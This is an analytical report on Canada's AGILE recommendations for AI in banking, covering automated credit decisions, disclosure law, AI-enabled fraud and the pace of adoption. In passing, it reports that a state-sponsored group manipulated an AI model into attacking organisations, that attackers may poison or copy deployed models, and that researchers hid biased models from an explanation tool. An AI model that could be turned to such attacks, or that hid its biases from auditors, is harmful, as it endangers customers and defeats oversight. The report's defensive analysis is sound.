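The officers reverse 34 decisions, but more than half of those reversals produce loans that the bank should not have made, and the officers miss 35 of the 50 people who were wrongly rejected. The number of reversals therefore doesn't show how well the officers catch the model's errors. The bank could measure that by planting applications with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the officers find. AGILE's advice to test controls frequently should cover people as well as software. If the officers find few of the planted errors, the bank should give them more time and show them the underlying records before it relies on their approval.

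### What the customer would be told

Nadia can question the system only if she knows it exists. When MPs were studying Bill C-27, an earlier attempt at privacy reform, the consumer advocate Sara Eve Levac told them that people who are refused a credit card get no explanation that would reveal whether the decision was automated. She recommended that companies be required to tell applicants when it was (openparliament.ca). In the United States, Consumer Reports (2026) likewise argues that most people can't tell when a company is using AI on them.

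AGILE's answer is "tiered" disclosure, in which customers choose how much detail they want, from a short summary to comprehensive technical information. The sponsors provide no sample wording. An advertising trade body, IAB Canada (2022), did so for automated loan applications. It suggested telling applicants that automated processing could lead to a refusal, which records the system might analyse, and how to ask questions or give feedback. A bank that followed both sets of advice might tell Nadia something like this:

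| Tier | What the bank tells Nadia |
|---|---|
| Summary, in the refusal letter | An automated system scored the application and a loan officer made the final decision. The main reasons were irregular income and a high card balance. She can correct her information or ask for another review. |
| Detail, in her online account | The bank used 12 months of transactions and a credit report. It found no salary deposits after April. Her score was 580 and the pass mark was 610. |
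| Technical, in a public document | The type of model, its training data, its error rates for different groups, and known weaknesses, such as its handling of recent job changes. |

The middle tier helps Nadia most, because she knows that her employer has paid her every two weeks since April. She may never open it, though, so the letter has to include the main reasons and how to correct them. A bank whose summary said only "we use advanced technology to assess applications" could claim to have tiered disclosure while telling most customers nothing useful. The technical tier would mainly help researchers and consumer groups, who can look for patterns that no single applicant could see.

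The sponsors also want customers to have "meaningful opportunities to opt out" of AI, where possible, without losing access to products. For a loan, opting out would presumably mean that an employee assesses the application by hand. If that takes two weeks and the automated route takes ten minutes, someone buying a car may lose it to another buyer. Opting out would then be of little use, even though the loan was still available. A bank could test whether its manual route is a real alternative by comparing waiting times, interest rates and approval rates for similar applicants on both routes.

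Even the manual route may still involve automation, because the employee would probably look at a credit score that a bureau's software had calculated. Elsewhere in the final report, the sponsors advise institutions to explain "the limits of opting out", and this is one of them.

### Explaining a score

With a simple model, the bank can explain a score by listing the points each factor added or took away. Complex models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose Nadia's bank runs its model on four versions of her application:

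| Income record | Card balance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Low | 630 |
| Irregular | Low | 620 |
| Steady | High | 620 |
| Irregular | High | 580 |

Irregular income or a high card balance alone lowers a score by 10 points, but both together lower it by 50. There is no single correct way to divide those 50 points between them. Irregular income accounts for 10 points if the bank counts it first and 40 if the bank counts the card balance first. The explanation tool SHAP would average these two figures and assign 25 points to each factor.

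Correcting Nadia's income record would raise her score from 580 to 620, and she would get the loan. An employee who relied on the tool's average might tell her that the correction would raise her score only to 605, which is below the pass mark. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but the employee used an average to predict the effect of one particular change.

The bank can answer that question just by correcting the record and running the model again, even if nobody understands how the model works inside. The new result would show whether the mistake was why Nadia didn't get the loan, though not whether the model is fair or its rules make sense.

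### What Canadian law requires

Nadia's current rights depend partly on where she lives. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law that applies to banks, lets people see and correct the personal information an organisation holds about them, but it has no specific rule on automated decisions. Some provincial laws, such as Ontario's Consumer Reporting Act, require lenders to notify applicants when a refusal is based on information from a credit bureau, whether or not AI was involved.

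Quebec's privacy law goes further by imposing a disclosure duty when an organisation makes a decision exclusively through automated processing. Mondaq describes this duty as relevant to financial firms. According to Torys (2022), the organisation must notify the person at the time of the decision and give them a way to submit comments to someone who can review it. On request, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors behind the decision. These duties have applied since September 2023. They clearly bind a Quebec credit union, but whether they apply to banks is less certain because banks fall under federal jurisdiction.

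The word "exclusively" leaves a large gap. When the Quebec law was still a bill, Fasken's *5 new rules for automated decision making* used the example of a loan to explain that the bill would cover a system that makes the decision by itself, but not one that gives a report to an employee who decides. On that reading, Nadia would lose her rights to notice and reasons because a loan officer agreed with the score. A lender that followed AGILE's advice and added a human reviewer could therefore owe its customers less information, even if the reviewer rarely changed anything.

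Bill C-36, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would close this gap. According to Blakes, the bill covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. Gowling WLG explains that its duties apply when a prediction, recommendation or decision could have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. A refused car loan would probably qualify, though a lender could dispute that.

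| | Quebec's law | Bill C-36 | AGILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed | Voluntary |
| Does it cover Nadia's refusal? | Probably not, because an officer decided | Probably | Yes |
| What she learns without asking | That the decision was automated | A general public account of how the bank uses such systems | That AI shaped the decision, "when appropriate and possible" |
| Explanation | Information used, reasons and principal factors, on request | Type and source of information and principal factors, on request | How the system reached its conclusion, "to the extent technically feasible" |
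| Human review | She can submit comments to someone able to review the decision | She can write to an employee able to review the decision | Oversight "where possible and appropriate" |

The bill does not fully address Levac's objection. Nadia would not learn from a general public account of a bank's systems that one of them had scored her application, and she might never think to ask for an explanation. Quebec's approach is better here because customers receive the notice with the decision.

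Gowling WLG puts the maximum administrative penalty under the bill at $10 million or 3% of an organisation's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. People could also sue for damages once the authorities had established a violation. The advocacy group OpenMedia welcomes the stronger privacy rights, but its *Fix Bill C-36* objects to moving enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new commission that would report to the AI minister. That minister is also responsible for attracting investment in AI. The commission depends on a separate bill, C-34.

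The bill is unlikely to help Nadia soon. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* reports that Parliament had yet to decide on the bill when it was about to return from its summer break (Rijo, 2026). The law professor Michael Geist (2026) reviewed the steps that would have to follow the bill's passage and concluded that Canadians would probably see no substantive reform until 2030 or later.

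### Do the qualifiers hollow out the promise?

Most of what AGILE offers a customer like Nadia is qualified by a phrase such as "where possible" or "to the extent technically feasible". The sponsors do not define these phrases or say who should judge whether an institution has met them, so in practice the bank would judge itself.

Some flexibility is justified. A person can't review every card payment that a fraud system blocks within a fraction of a second, and a bank should not tell suspected criminals how it spotted them. Complex models also can't yet be fully explained. If banks had to promise a complete explanation of every decision, some would give up models that predict defaults more accurately, and others would give convincing but wrong explanations. Researchers at Irvine and Harvard showed that explanations can mislead in this way when they hid biased models from SHAP and a similar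 tool.

These reasons are weak in Nadia's case. The bank knows that a model scored her application, so it can say so in the letter. It can delay a car loan decision by an hour while an employee looks at her deposits. Even if the model is opaque, the bank can list the data it used and run the model again with a corrected record. A full account of how the model's calculations produced 580 may be technically infeasible, but she does not need one to show that her salary is missing.

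What the bank should do is less clear if it can't reliably identify the principal factors behind a refusal. A lender could choose a very opaque model because it is slightly more accurate, and under the feasibility test it could then explain less because of that opacity. Bill C-36, as Gowling WLG describes it, would require disclosure of the principal factors on request, with no exception for technical difficulty. A lender would have to consider this requirement before choosing a model.

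The sponsors could keep their qualifiers and still offer customers a firm minimum. That minimum could require a bank to tell anyone refused a loan that a model was involved, what main data it used, where the data came from, and the main reasons for the refusal. The bank could also have to offer a review by someone who can reverse the decision. "To the extent technically feasible" would then apply only to explanations beyond the minimum. A bank whose model could not meet the minimum would have to use another model for refusals.

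### Challenging the decision

AGILE's sponsors want institutions to offer "timely redress" when an AI-driven outcome is negative and seems unfair. When the final report came out, FCAC stressed that institutions remain accountable for such outcomes. Nadia's bank therefore could not tell her to complain to the supplier whose software mislabelled her pay.

She would first send the bank a letter from her employer or a few pay slips. The bank would correct her employer record and run the model again, which would produce a score of 620. Someone other than the first loan officer, with the authority to approve the application, should then review it. If the bank still refused, she could make a formal complaint. Federal rules give banks 56 days to deal with a complaint before the customer can take it to an outside ombudsman, and by then someone else would probably have bought the car. The sponsors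 do not say how quick redress must be to count as timely.

The bank also has to be able to reconstruct its decision. Consumer Reports points out that traditional consumer protection assumes a product stays the same long enough to be evaluated, while AI systems may change as they take in new data. If the bank has updated its model since refusing Nadia, a new score might differ for reasons unrelated to her salary, so the bank should keep the version of the model it used and the data as it stood that day. In a white paper, Consumer Reports also proposes a standard for financial AI that includes duties on consumer control, accountability and remedy.

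Nadia's complaint may also help applicants who didn't complain. If the supplier's software mislabelled the pay of 400 applicants and only 5% of them complained, a bank that handled each complaint separately would fix 20 cases and leave 380 people without loans they may have qualified for. With good lineage records, the bank could find and rescore every application that used the faulty label, then contact the people it had wrongly refused.

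## Defending against AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks

AI has made it easier for fraudsters to pose as a bank's customers, its employees or the bank itself. At the May 2025 security workshop, OSFI and its co-hosts asked participants which AI-related cybersecurity challenges were most acute. Of the participants, 71% chose social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access, and 40% chose deepfake identity fraud.

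Participants named their top three hurdles inside institutions, and the most common answer, chosen by 60%, was that AI advances faster than risk management can adapt. OSFI describes these participants as considering it the most significant hurdle. However, the published shares add up to 256%, consistent with multiple answers per person, and the poll shows only that 60% included this hurdle in their top three.

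In the financial crime workshop's poll that October, 89% of respondents expected AI to increase fraud the most, 9% chose money laundering and 2% chose insider threats, according to Investment Executive. More fraud also brings more laundering, because fraudsters have to launder what they steal.

### How AI changes four threats

Criminals can now use AI to mimic a voice with little skill and a few seconds of audio, which they can often find on social media. They can then phone a bank posing as one of its wealthy clients, or phone a parent posing as their child in trouble.

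Two cases in Barr (2025), *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, show how much depends on the target's response. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup reportedly sent thieves $25 million after a video meeting with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. At Ferrari, an executive took a call from someone using a fake of the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer, and the caller failed despite the convincing voice.

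A synthetic identity combines real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. Because there is no such person to notice and report an unfamiliar account, the fraud can last longer than ordinary identity theft. AI can generate the face and voice required for remote identity checks. According to OSFI, North Korean operatives used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at North American firms and gained access to internal systems. Institutions therefore need to treat hiring as a security matter.

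AI also lets one person attack many targets at once and adapt each attack to its target. A speaker at the security workshop described a shift from one attacker launching one attack to one attacker causing millions of incidents at once. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported disrupting a state-sponsored group that had manipulated one of its models into attacking companies and governments autonomously. OSFI addressed this danger again in a 2026 bulletin on frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Institutions become more exposed when they connect AI systems to the public, because attackers may try to corrupt a model's data or extract a copy of the model.

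Money launderers move criminal proceeds around until the money looks legitimate. Banks look for them partly with rules based on patterns investigators have seen before. When launderers use AI to change the pattern, a bank has to notice the change, write and test a new rule, and retrain its staff. OSFI and its co-sponsors warn that laundering techniques often change faster than banks can adapt. Each bank also sees only its own part of a network that may run through casinos, payment companies and other countries.

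### Why institutions lag

People at the financial crime workshop often saw fraudsters as "10 steps ahead" and institutions as largely reactive. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. An attempted fraud is worthwhile for a criminal if

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what a successful attempt brings in, and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a success brings in $2,000. If each attempt takes $5 worth of someone's time, the criminal breaks even with one success in 400 attempts. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, one in 40,000 is enough. Better-informed customers might halve the success rate from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. That would spare half the victims, but the fraud would still pay, and the criminal could recover the lost income by sending twice as many messages.

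Defenders' costs do not fall in the same way. Barr points out that companies have to review and test a defence before they use it, and that a single failure can be very costly, while a criminal loses almost nothing on a failed attempt. He therefore wants governments to deter attacks with heavier penalties and more enforcement. This is harder when the criminals are abroad because, according to Investment Executive, they are less likely to be detected and prosecuted. AI has also lowered the language barrier that used to hold many of them back.

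In the workshop's poll, 48% of respondents named cost and limited resources as the biggest obstacle to adopting AI against financial crime. Participants said organisations were mostly using AI to save money, and they wanted firms to make detection more effective before making it cheaper. Some of the savings may do damage later, because investigators have traditionally learned their trade in entry-level jobs, and fewer people will get that experience if AI takes over those jobs.

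Whether a defence is too expensive also depends on who pays for the fraud. A bank that spends $1 million to prevent $3 million in losses saves money if the losses would have been its own, but not if they would have fallen on its customers. Customers often bear the loss when a criminal persuades them to send the money themselves. The poll did not separate a lack of money from a lack of incentive to spend it.

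### What the headline figures measure

AGILE's sponsors quote a twentyfold rise in deepfake attacks, a figure Barr took from Signicat, a European company that sells identity checks. Signicat reported in a press release, available as Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025), that deepfakes had risen from 0.1% to about 6.5% of the fraud attempts it detected.

Those numbers are inconsistent. A change from 0.1% to 6.5% is a 65-fold rise, while an increase of 2,137% is about 22-fold and would require a starting share of about 0.3%. Rounding can't explain the gap. The source of the shares is also unclear, because the only method the release describes is an online survey of 1,206 fraud decision-makers in seven European countries. Deepfake attempts have very probably increased a lot, but the twentyfold figure is poor evidence of how much, and it includes no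 Canadian data.

Other companies' figures differ widely because each company counts something different. Entrust's *Deepfakes, social engineering and injection attacks on the rise* (2025) puts deepfakes at one in five biometric fraud attempts, such as attempts to fool a face scan. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) puts them at 1% of failed identity checks. Both companies sell identity checks, and neither figure can include undetected deepfakes.

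The sponsors also state that 91% of financial institutions worldwide are reconsidering voice verification, which identifies callers by the sound of their voice. The figure comes from a survey by BioCatch (2024), which sells a rival method based on how people behave when they bank online. BioCatch surveyed 600 officials in 11 countries, so the 91% refers to officials rather than institutions, and several may have worked for the same bank. These officials said their organisations were "rethinking" voice verification for "big customers". "Rethinking" could mean anything from discussing the method to abandoning it, and the finding doesn't cover ordinary customers.

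The estimate that 90% to 95% of fraud goes unreported is Canadian, but its original source is uncertain. The sponsors credit the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which collects fraud reports nationally and uses the estimate, while Money.ca attributes it to Statistics Canada.

A poll suggests that few scam victims report to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The Angus Reid Institute found that scammers had taken money or personal information from 30% of Canadians since 2024, or roughly ten million adults in two years, according to CTV News' *4 in 5 Canadians targeted by scams as fraud losses top $638M*. The centre received 108,878 reports in 2024, according to its *Fraud Prevention Month 2025* (2025). Two years of reports at that rate would equal only about 2% of those victims, although some of them probably lost very little or told only their bank.

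The estimate concerns the number of frauds, and someone who loses $50,000 is probably more likely to report it than someone who loses $50. Multiplying reported losses by ten or twenty would therefore probably overstate the true total.

Reported losses have recently levelled off. The 2025 figure in the table is from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026), and the latest figure is from the Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026).

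| Period | Reported losses | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $638 million | $53.2 million |
| 2025 | $704 million | $58.7 million |
| January to June 2026 | $351 million | $58.5 million |

These totals do not show the explosive growth that the deepfake figures might suggest, though late reports may still raise the 2026 figure. The totals also do not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. Criminals may be using AI to replace older methods without stealing more overall, defences may be improving, or fewer victims may be reporting fraud.

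### Logins, payments and AI detection

The sponsors spread their advice on fraud and intrusion across all five AGILE headings:

| Heading | Defences |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Directors who understand AI risks, and disinformation campaigns on the list of emerging risks |
| Guardrails | Basic cyber hygiene, care when bringing in new staff, and a habit of questioning unexpected requests |
| Innovation | AI that detects and helps report suspicious activity, and "zero trust" security, which verifies every request for access |
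| Learning | Training for employees and customers |
| Ecosystem Resiliency | Multi-factor authentication, digital identity and shared threat information |

An institution that assigned each heading to a different department would worsen an existing lack of collaboration. More than 40% of respondents to BioCatch's survey said their company handled fraud and financial crime in separate departments that did not collaborate. A fraud team that finds an account full of stolen money has information that the anti-money laundering team needs.

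Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, in addition to a password. It works well against a criminal who has only a stolen password. The sponsors call it a "low-cost, high-impact" control and list it under Ecosystem Resiliency, although a bank can introduce it on its own.

Login security does much less for a customer whom a criminal has persuaded to log in and send money. Investment fraud made up $351 million of the losses reported in 2025, about half the total, according to Money.ca. Relationship scams added $63 million and job scams $51 million. Victims of these frauds often make the payments themselves, so the bank has to examine the payment as well as the login. Barr recommends that banks scrutinise the recipients of large or unusual payments and review suspicious payments before releasing the money. This delays some legitimate payments,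 but Barr thinks customers should appreciate "a little friction".

A bank with more accurate fraud detection interrupts fewer legitimate payments. Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its AI catches 90% of the frauds. If the AI also wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments, the bank stops 180 frauds and about 10,000 legitimate payments, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct. If the AI wrongly flags only 0.1%, false alarms drop to about 1,000, and 15% of alerts are correct. For a bank with a limited number of investigators, reducing false alarms can therefore matter more than catching a few extra frauds.

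The same problem affects the suspicious transaction reports that institutions must send to FINTRAC. The sponsors suggest automating these reports and want AI to make transaction monitoring better and more consistent. A system that only increased the number of reports would add to the workload of FINTRAC's analysts without necessarily giving them more information.

Survey estimates of how many institutions use AI to detect fraud vary widely. Signicat put the share at 22%, while nearly three-quarters of BioCatch's respondents said their employer used AI to detect fraud or financial crime. The samples and questions differed, and neither figure measures how much fraud the tools stopped. A bank could measure this by running a new detector alongside its old one on the same payments for a few months, then comparing how much confirmed fraud each caught for the same number of false alarms.

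Results from such a test might not hold for long. In a later BioCatch survey of 1,440 people at banks in 25 countries, 72% thought it would be very difficult to tell legitimate AI-assisted actions from malicious ones once AI agents were common, according to CIO&Leader's *84% of Banking Leaders in India Report Rising Fraud Losses*. BioCatch stands to gain from such worries, but this one is plausible because some detectors learn how a customer usually types and moves around the bank's website, and they lose that information when an AI agent does the banking.

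### Training staff and customers

Many companies train staff by sending fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and seeing who clicks. According to DiSabatino (2025), *AI threats call for smarter training in financial services*, participants in the security workshop suggested replacing these deceptive simulations with realistic scenarios and habit-building, which would not damage employees' trust.

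Surprise tests are one of the best ways to find out whether training has changed what people do, so an institution could keep them but make them less humiliating. It could tell everyone that test calls will come sometime in the next three months, compare teams that have had the new training with teams that haven't, and keep individual results private.

AGILE's sponsors want training to teach employees to recognise "subtle abnormalities" and to question unverified requests that seem to come from someone in authority. Spotting abnormalities will become less useful as deepfakes improve, and the sponsors warn that criminals' techniques are quickly outpacing internal training. A rule such as always calling the chief financial officer back on a number from the company directory should stay useful longer, because employees who follow it don't have to judge whether the face on the screen is real.

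*Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024), published by FS-ISAC, an industry group that shares information on cyber threats, reports that six in ten executives said their firms had no protocols for deepfake risks. Such protocols have to cover requests from senior executives, who are the easiest people to imitate because so many recordings of them are public. A junior employee may also be afraid to hang up on an executive.

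Overconfidence is a problem for customers. Wealth Professional's *Rising fraud losses expose Canada’s ‘confidence paradox’* describes investors who believe they can spot scams while losses mount. A campaign that teaches people to listen for a robotic voice could make them more confident without making them safer. Teaching them to hang up and call the number on their bank card would be better. This advice fits frauds in which callers pose as bank investigators, one of the types that the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre found notably active in early 2026.

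Public campaigns are difficult to judge from national figures. Reported losses had risen again before federal agencies ran their 22nd annual Fraud Prevention Month in March 2026, but losses might have risen faster without the campaigns. A campaign that persuades more victims to come forward will also push reported losses up.

Firms covered by the money laundering law also have to train their staff, and some do it badly. DLA Piper (2026) lists specialised training among five areas in which FINTRAC had found deficiencies. AMLP Forum's *FINTRAC imposes an administrative monetary penalty* lists a lack of ongoing staff training among the failures behind a penalty of about $91,000 against the Northern Isga Foundation. Firms must also review the effectiveness of their compliance programmes every two years, and they could use those reviews to check whether trained employees spot more suspicious transactions,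 not just whether everyone attended the course.

### Proving who someone is

A bank that opens accounts online may ask for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face, but AI can fake both. More than 70% of respondents to a BioCatch survey said their company had found synthetic identities among new clients in the previous year.

A secure digital identity could replace the photo with a cryptographic credential. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would check a person's identity once and put a digitally signed credential on their phone. The bank would then verify the signature mathematically instead of judging whether a picture looks genuine. Criminals who can imitate a face with a deepfake still couldn't forge the signature without the issuer's secret key.

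Criminals would then have more reason to attack the issuer, because anyone who fooled it would get a credential that every bank accepts. People who lost their phones would need to replace their credentials, and a caller with a cloned voice might exploit a careless replacement process. Older people and others without a suitable phone would need another way to prove who they are, also with strong checks.

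A digital identity could help against investment fraud by making it harder for criminals to open the accounts that receive the money. This is a good reason to require it, or an equally strong check, for every new account and not just for large loans. It would do little to stop victims from sending money, because they would pass the identity check.

Canada, like most countries, lacks a universally adopted secure digital identity, according to OSFI and its co-sponsors. They suggest only that the public and private sectors "evaluate the establishment of a national strategy". They also call for stronger identity checks when customers join and make transactions, which institutions can introduce now. An institution could also require remote employees to verify their identity in person before giving them access to sensitive systems.

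### Why warnings travel slowly

A criminal might use an account at one bank to collect money from victims at three others. Each victim's bank would see only a single payment to a stranger. If the three banks shared information about these payments, they would see that their customers had all paid the same new account within an hour, and they could warn the bank holding that account before the criminal moved the money.

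People in the industry generally want more information sharing. In the 2024 BioCatch survey, 88% supported it, according to ABA Banking Journal. OSFI and its co-sponsors name three obstacles: the time it takes to anonymise information, privacy obligations, and competition.

AGILE's proposal to share "anonymized threat indicators" will probably help more against cyberattacks than against fraud. A bank can share the web address behind a phishing campaign, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious program, without identifying any customer. But a warning about a criminal's account isn't useful to other banks without the account number.

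Privacy law slows information sharing between banks for a good reason. If a bank mislabels a salary from abroad and wrongly flags an honest customer, a fast warning system could spread the mistake to every other bank within hours. The customer might lose several accounts without finding out why. The Government of Canada's *2025 Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Risks in Canada* (2025) includes privacy among the priorities to balance against the integrity of the financial system.

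Competition also discourages banks from sharing warnings. A bank that reports a near miss reveals a weakness to its rivals, and it can benefit from their warnings without reporting anything itself. The sponsors want to remove barriers to voluntary exchange, but banks would still be free to take warnings without giving any. A duty to report serious attempts at fraud or cyberattacks would address that problem more directly.

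Canada's division of powers adds to the delay. Participants in the financial crime workshop said no single jurisdiction can take a case from detection to conviction, according to Investment Executive.

Some Canadian projects avoid the privacy problem by sharing descriptions of suspicious patterns instead of names. DLA Piper (2025) describes Project Protect, which a Bank of Montreal employee started in 2016 with FINTRAC's support to help businesses recognise payments linked to human trafficking. A similar project on fentanyl led to a significant increase in suspicious transaction reports. This increase suggests that institutions act on good descriptions, though it does not prove that there was less trafficking. However, descriptions become outdated when criminals change their behaviour, which AI helps them do.

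In 2025, the federal government introduced the Strong Borders Act, which proposed changes to the money laundering law. Its aims included better information sharing across institutions, according to Lynch (2026), *Canadian Financial Crime Trends & Technology*. AGILE's sponsors evidently still considered the legal problem unsolved in March 2026, because they listed "clear legal and privacy frameworks" for sharing threat information as work for the short to medium term. To be useful against fraud, such a framework would have to let banks share account details before proving that a crime took place. It would also need a quick way for wrongly flagged customers to clear their names at every bank that received the warning.

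## Innovation and learning: the case for faster adoption and the skills it needs

A bank usually needs its own AI to catch criminals who use AI, and AGILE's sponsors worry that institutions will adopt it too slowly. One forum participant said that "the biggest risk is not doing enough". According to OSFI, people at the October 2025 stability workshop often expressed this view, and the sponsors repeated a version of it in the conclusion of their final report.

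They reason that slow adopters may lose business to rivals, including technology firms that enter banking. Slow adopters may also miss attacks that better tools would have caught, and they give up productivity gains.

That October, Peter Routledge, the head of OSFI, asked more bluntly whether institutions were "bold enough to capture value for your customers and shareholders" or were "hiding behind incrementalism". He wanted them to challenge their regulator with new ideas instead of waiting for it to propose some.

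In 2024, OSFI and FCAC published the results of a voluntary questionnaire they had sent to institutions in December 2023. Many respondents said they were waiting to fully commit to AI until new rules were in place, including OSFI's final guideline on model risk and Bill C-27, which Parliament never passed.

In 2024, however, the two agencies were more neutral about adoption. They said each institution should decide after an informed evaluation of the benefits and risks in its own circumstances. An institution could do this and still turn a project down.

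### Safety and profit

The case for faster adoption rests on both safety and profit, which justify different projects. The clearest safety reason is defence against attackers. RBC, for example, uses advanced AI models to detect and fix security breaches, according to Chouiekh's *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks* (2026). Attackers can use advanced models too, so delaying this work makes a bank less safe.

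That does not justify rushing to offer customers an AI financial adviser on their phones. Such an adviser could even make the bank easier to attack, because it would be open to the public.

Banks that fear falling behind their rivals are mostly worried about profit. A bank that launches a better AI adviser may take customers from the others, but once they all have one, none has an advantage, though customers may get better service. OSFI has a legitimate concern when a bank loses customers for years, because the bank becomes weaker. But this usually happens slowly enough for the bank to change course, while a security breach can do its damage in a day. Competition is therefore a good reason to invest steadily, but not to skip tests.

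The sponsors hope that productivity gains from AI will free skilled staff for work such as risk management, which would make institutions safer. They also recommend a "growth mindset", in which institutions use AI to expand and to support their employees, not to replace them. But a bank can instead cut jobs and keep the savings. In BNN Bloomberg's *Big Five banks leaning into AI while reporting higher Q4 profits* (2026), TD's chief executive said AI was helping the bank make progress on its cost reduction targets.

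### The cost of rushing

The sponsors themselves make many of the arguments against faster adoption. They warn about "hype-driven deployments" with no long-term plan or measure of success, and about senior leaders whose unrealistic expectations push staff towards quick wins. They also warn against building AI systems in isolation.

Suppose a bank's mortgage, credit card and call centre teams each buy their own AI assistant. Each team might see its purchase as a success, but the assistants work from separate copies of the customer records, so a customer who reports a change of income to one team may get advice from another team based on the old figure. If someone finds a security flaw in the assistants, the bank has three systems to fix, and its security team may not know about all three.

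OSFI and FCAC wrote in 2024 that the efficiency benefits of AI "do not offset risks". For example, the money a chatbot saves does not make it less likely to leak customer data.

The claim that doing too little is the *biggest* risk is hard to test. Nobody at the workshops measured whether slow adoption or careless adoption had harmed institutions more, and the sponsors did not rank their six categories of risk. There is also no threshold for doing "enough", and a bank that releases a chatbot quickly may still have done too little testing.

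### Did the forum favour adoption?

People who attend a forum on AI probably work with it more than their colleagues do, and some stand to gain from faster adoption. Participants complained about intense competition for investment budgets inside their institutions. A manager seeking money for AI would find it useful to quote a document, signed by five public bodies, that warns against underinvestment. Participants also asked for regulatory flexibility, which would make their projects easier.

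The sponsors list the types of organisation that attended but not how many people each sent, so it is unclear whether industry dominated the discussion. They could also point out that consumer advocates, academics and regulators took part, and that people inside institutions are the ones who know the consequences of delay. Routledge's interest in competition is also part of his job, because the law that governs OSFI requires it to have due regard to the need for institutions to compete effectively and take reasonable risks.

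These are fair answers, but an institution that had considered AI and decided against it had little reason to send anyone to the forum. Participants were therefore more likely to hear about projects that moved too slowly than about projects that institutions had rightly rejected.

### How quickly institutions are adopting AI

In the 2023 questionnaire, about 50% of institutions were using AI, up from about 30% in 2019, and OSFI and FCAC expected 70% to be using it by 2026, based on respondents' plans. These figures count an institution with one small tool the same as one with hundreds. Some respondents already used AI for important decisions such as insurance pricing, trading and credit, but most, particularly smaller ones, had only prototypes of generative AI.

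By late 2026, Canada's five largest banks did not look hesitant about adopting AI. The rankings in this table come from *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again* (Chouiekh, 2026) and cover 50 large banks worldwide. The benchmarking firm Evident scores the banks on AI talent, innovation, leadership and transparency.

| Bank | Evident rank, October 2026 | What it told investors in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
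| RBC | 3rd | It will introduce "agentic personal advisers" that anticipate clients' needs |
| TD | 10th | It uses AI for routine customer calls and to speed up credit decisions |
| BMO | 20th | Agentic AI is shortening calls about credit cards |
| CIBC | 21st | It is expanding its data capabilities and giving frontline staff better insights |
| Scotiabank | 30th | Its cybersecurity spending is growing faster than its technology budget |

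Evident's criteria do not include financial returns or safety. A ranking also cannot show that a bank is too slow, because some bank would rank 30th however fast they all moved. The average score rose 26% in a year. Scotiabank fell one place in 2026, but Evident's managing director of banking told Chouiekh that a lower rank may only mean that other banks are moving even faster.

All five banks placed in the top 15 for transparency, which is the result AGILE's sponsors quote. Only RBC and TD made the top 15 in the overall ranking for 2025.

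The sponsors also say that 72% of people in financial services use AI at work, the third-highest share of any industry. That figure matches one in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries. It includes anyone who uses AI at least every few months, and the survey's sample was not chosen to be representative of each industry. A nationally representative US survey by Gallup in August 2025 found that 58% of finance employees used AI at least a few times a year. Neither figure is specific to Canada, and both count people, unlike the forecast that 70% of Canadian institutions would use AI by 2026.

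The warning about doing too little therefore seems to fit smaller institutions better than the five largest banks.

### The $298 billion projection

To show what Canada could gain, AGILE's sponsors cite a projection that AI will add $298 billion to GDP from 2025 to 2035 and create an average of 41,500 jobs a year. The figures match those in the Vector Institute's *New study reveals AI’s $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025). The institute, an AI research organisation funded by governments and industry, commissioned the study from the consulting firm Deloitte.

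Deloitte used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand across the economy. The modellers entered estimates of how much AI raises productivity and how quickly firms adopt it, then compared the resulting economy with one without AI. The findings therefore depend heavily on those estimates.

The $298 billion is a running total for the whole economy, in 2017 prices, or about $27 billion a year. Deloitte expects labour productivity to be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise be, which is a worthwhile gain but a much more modest one than the total suggests.

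The sponsors say financial institutions could "capture much of" this value, although they put finance at only 7–8% of GDP. If the gains were spread in proportion to each industry's share of GDP, finance would get $21 billion to $24 billion over the whole period. It could get more because it uses AI more than most industries, but the sponsors don't estimate how much more.

In a note to Vector Institute's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, Deloitte warns that its model does not capture potential job displacement and that the study is not a full cost-benefit analysis. The study's figure of 41,500 jobs therefore does not rebut Citi's warning about displacement in finance.

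Another projection comes closer to estimating the cost of delay. Scale AI (2025), an organisation that promotes AI in Canadian industry, cites an analysis of generative AI in finance, manufacturing and retail. Together, the three industries would gain $18 billion over five years with slow adoption and $33 billion with fast adoption. The $15 billion difference covers only productivity and assumes that AI does not change wages.

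Fast adoption also depends on trust. According to AM800 CKLW, the best case in a forecast by the consulting firm PwC Canada requires businesses to trust AI, while its weaker scenarios assume, among other things, that mistrust slows adoption. A rushed project that harms customers could therefore reduce the gains that faster adoption is meant to bring.

### Data systems and test environments

The sponsors want institutions to put their data into standard formats, combine records that different departments keep separately, and replace old computer systems. This takes years and shows few results at first, so an institution looking for quick results will tend to neglect it. The work also puts more data within reach of a single intruder, which is a good reason to follow the sponsors' advice to modernise security at the same time and give each employee and AI agent access only to what they need.

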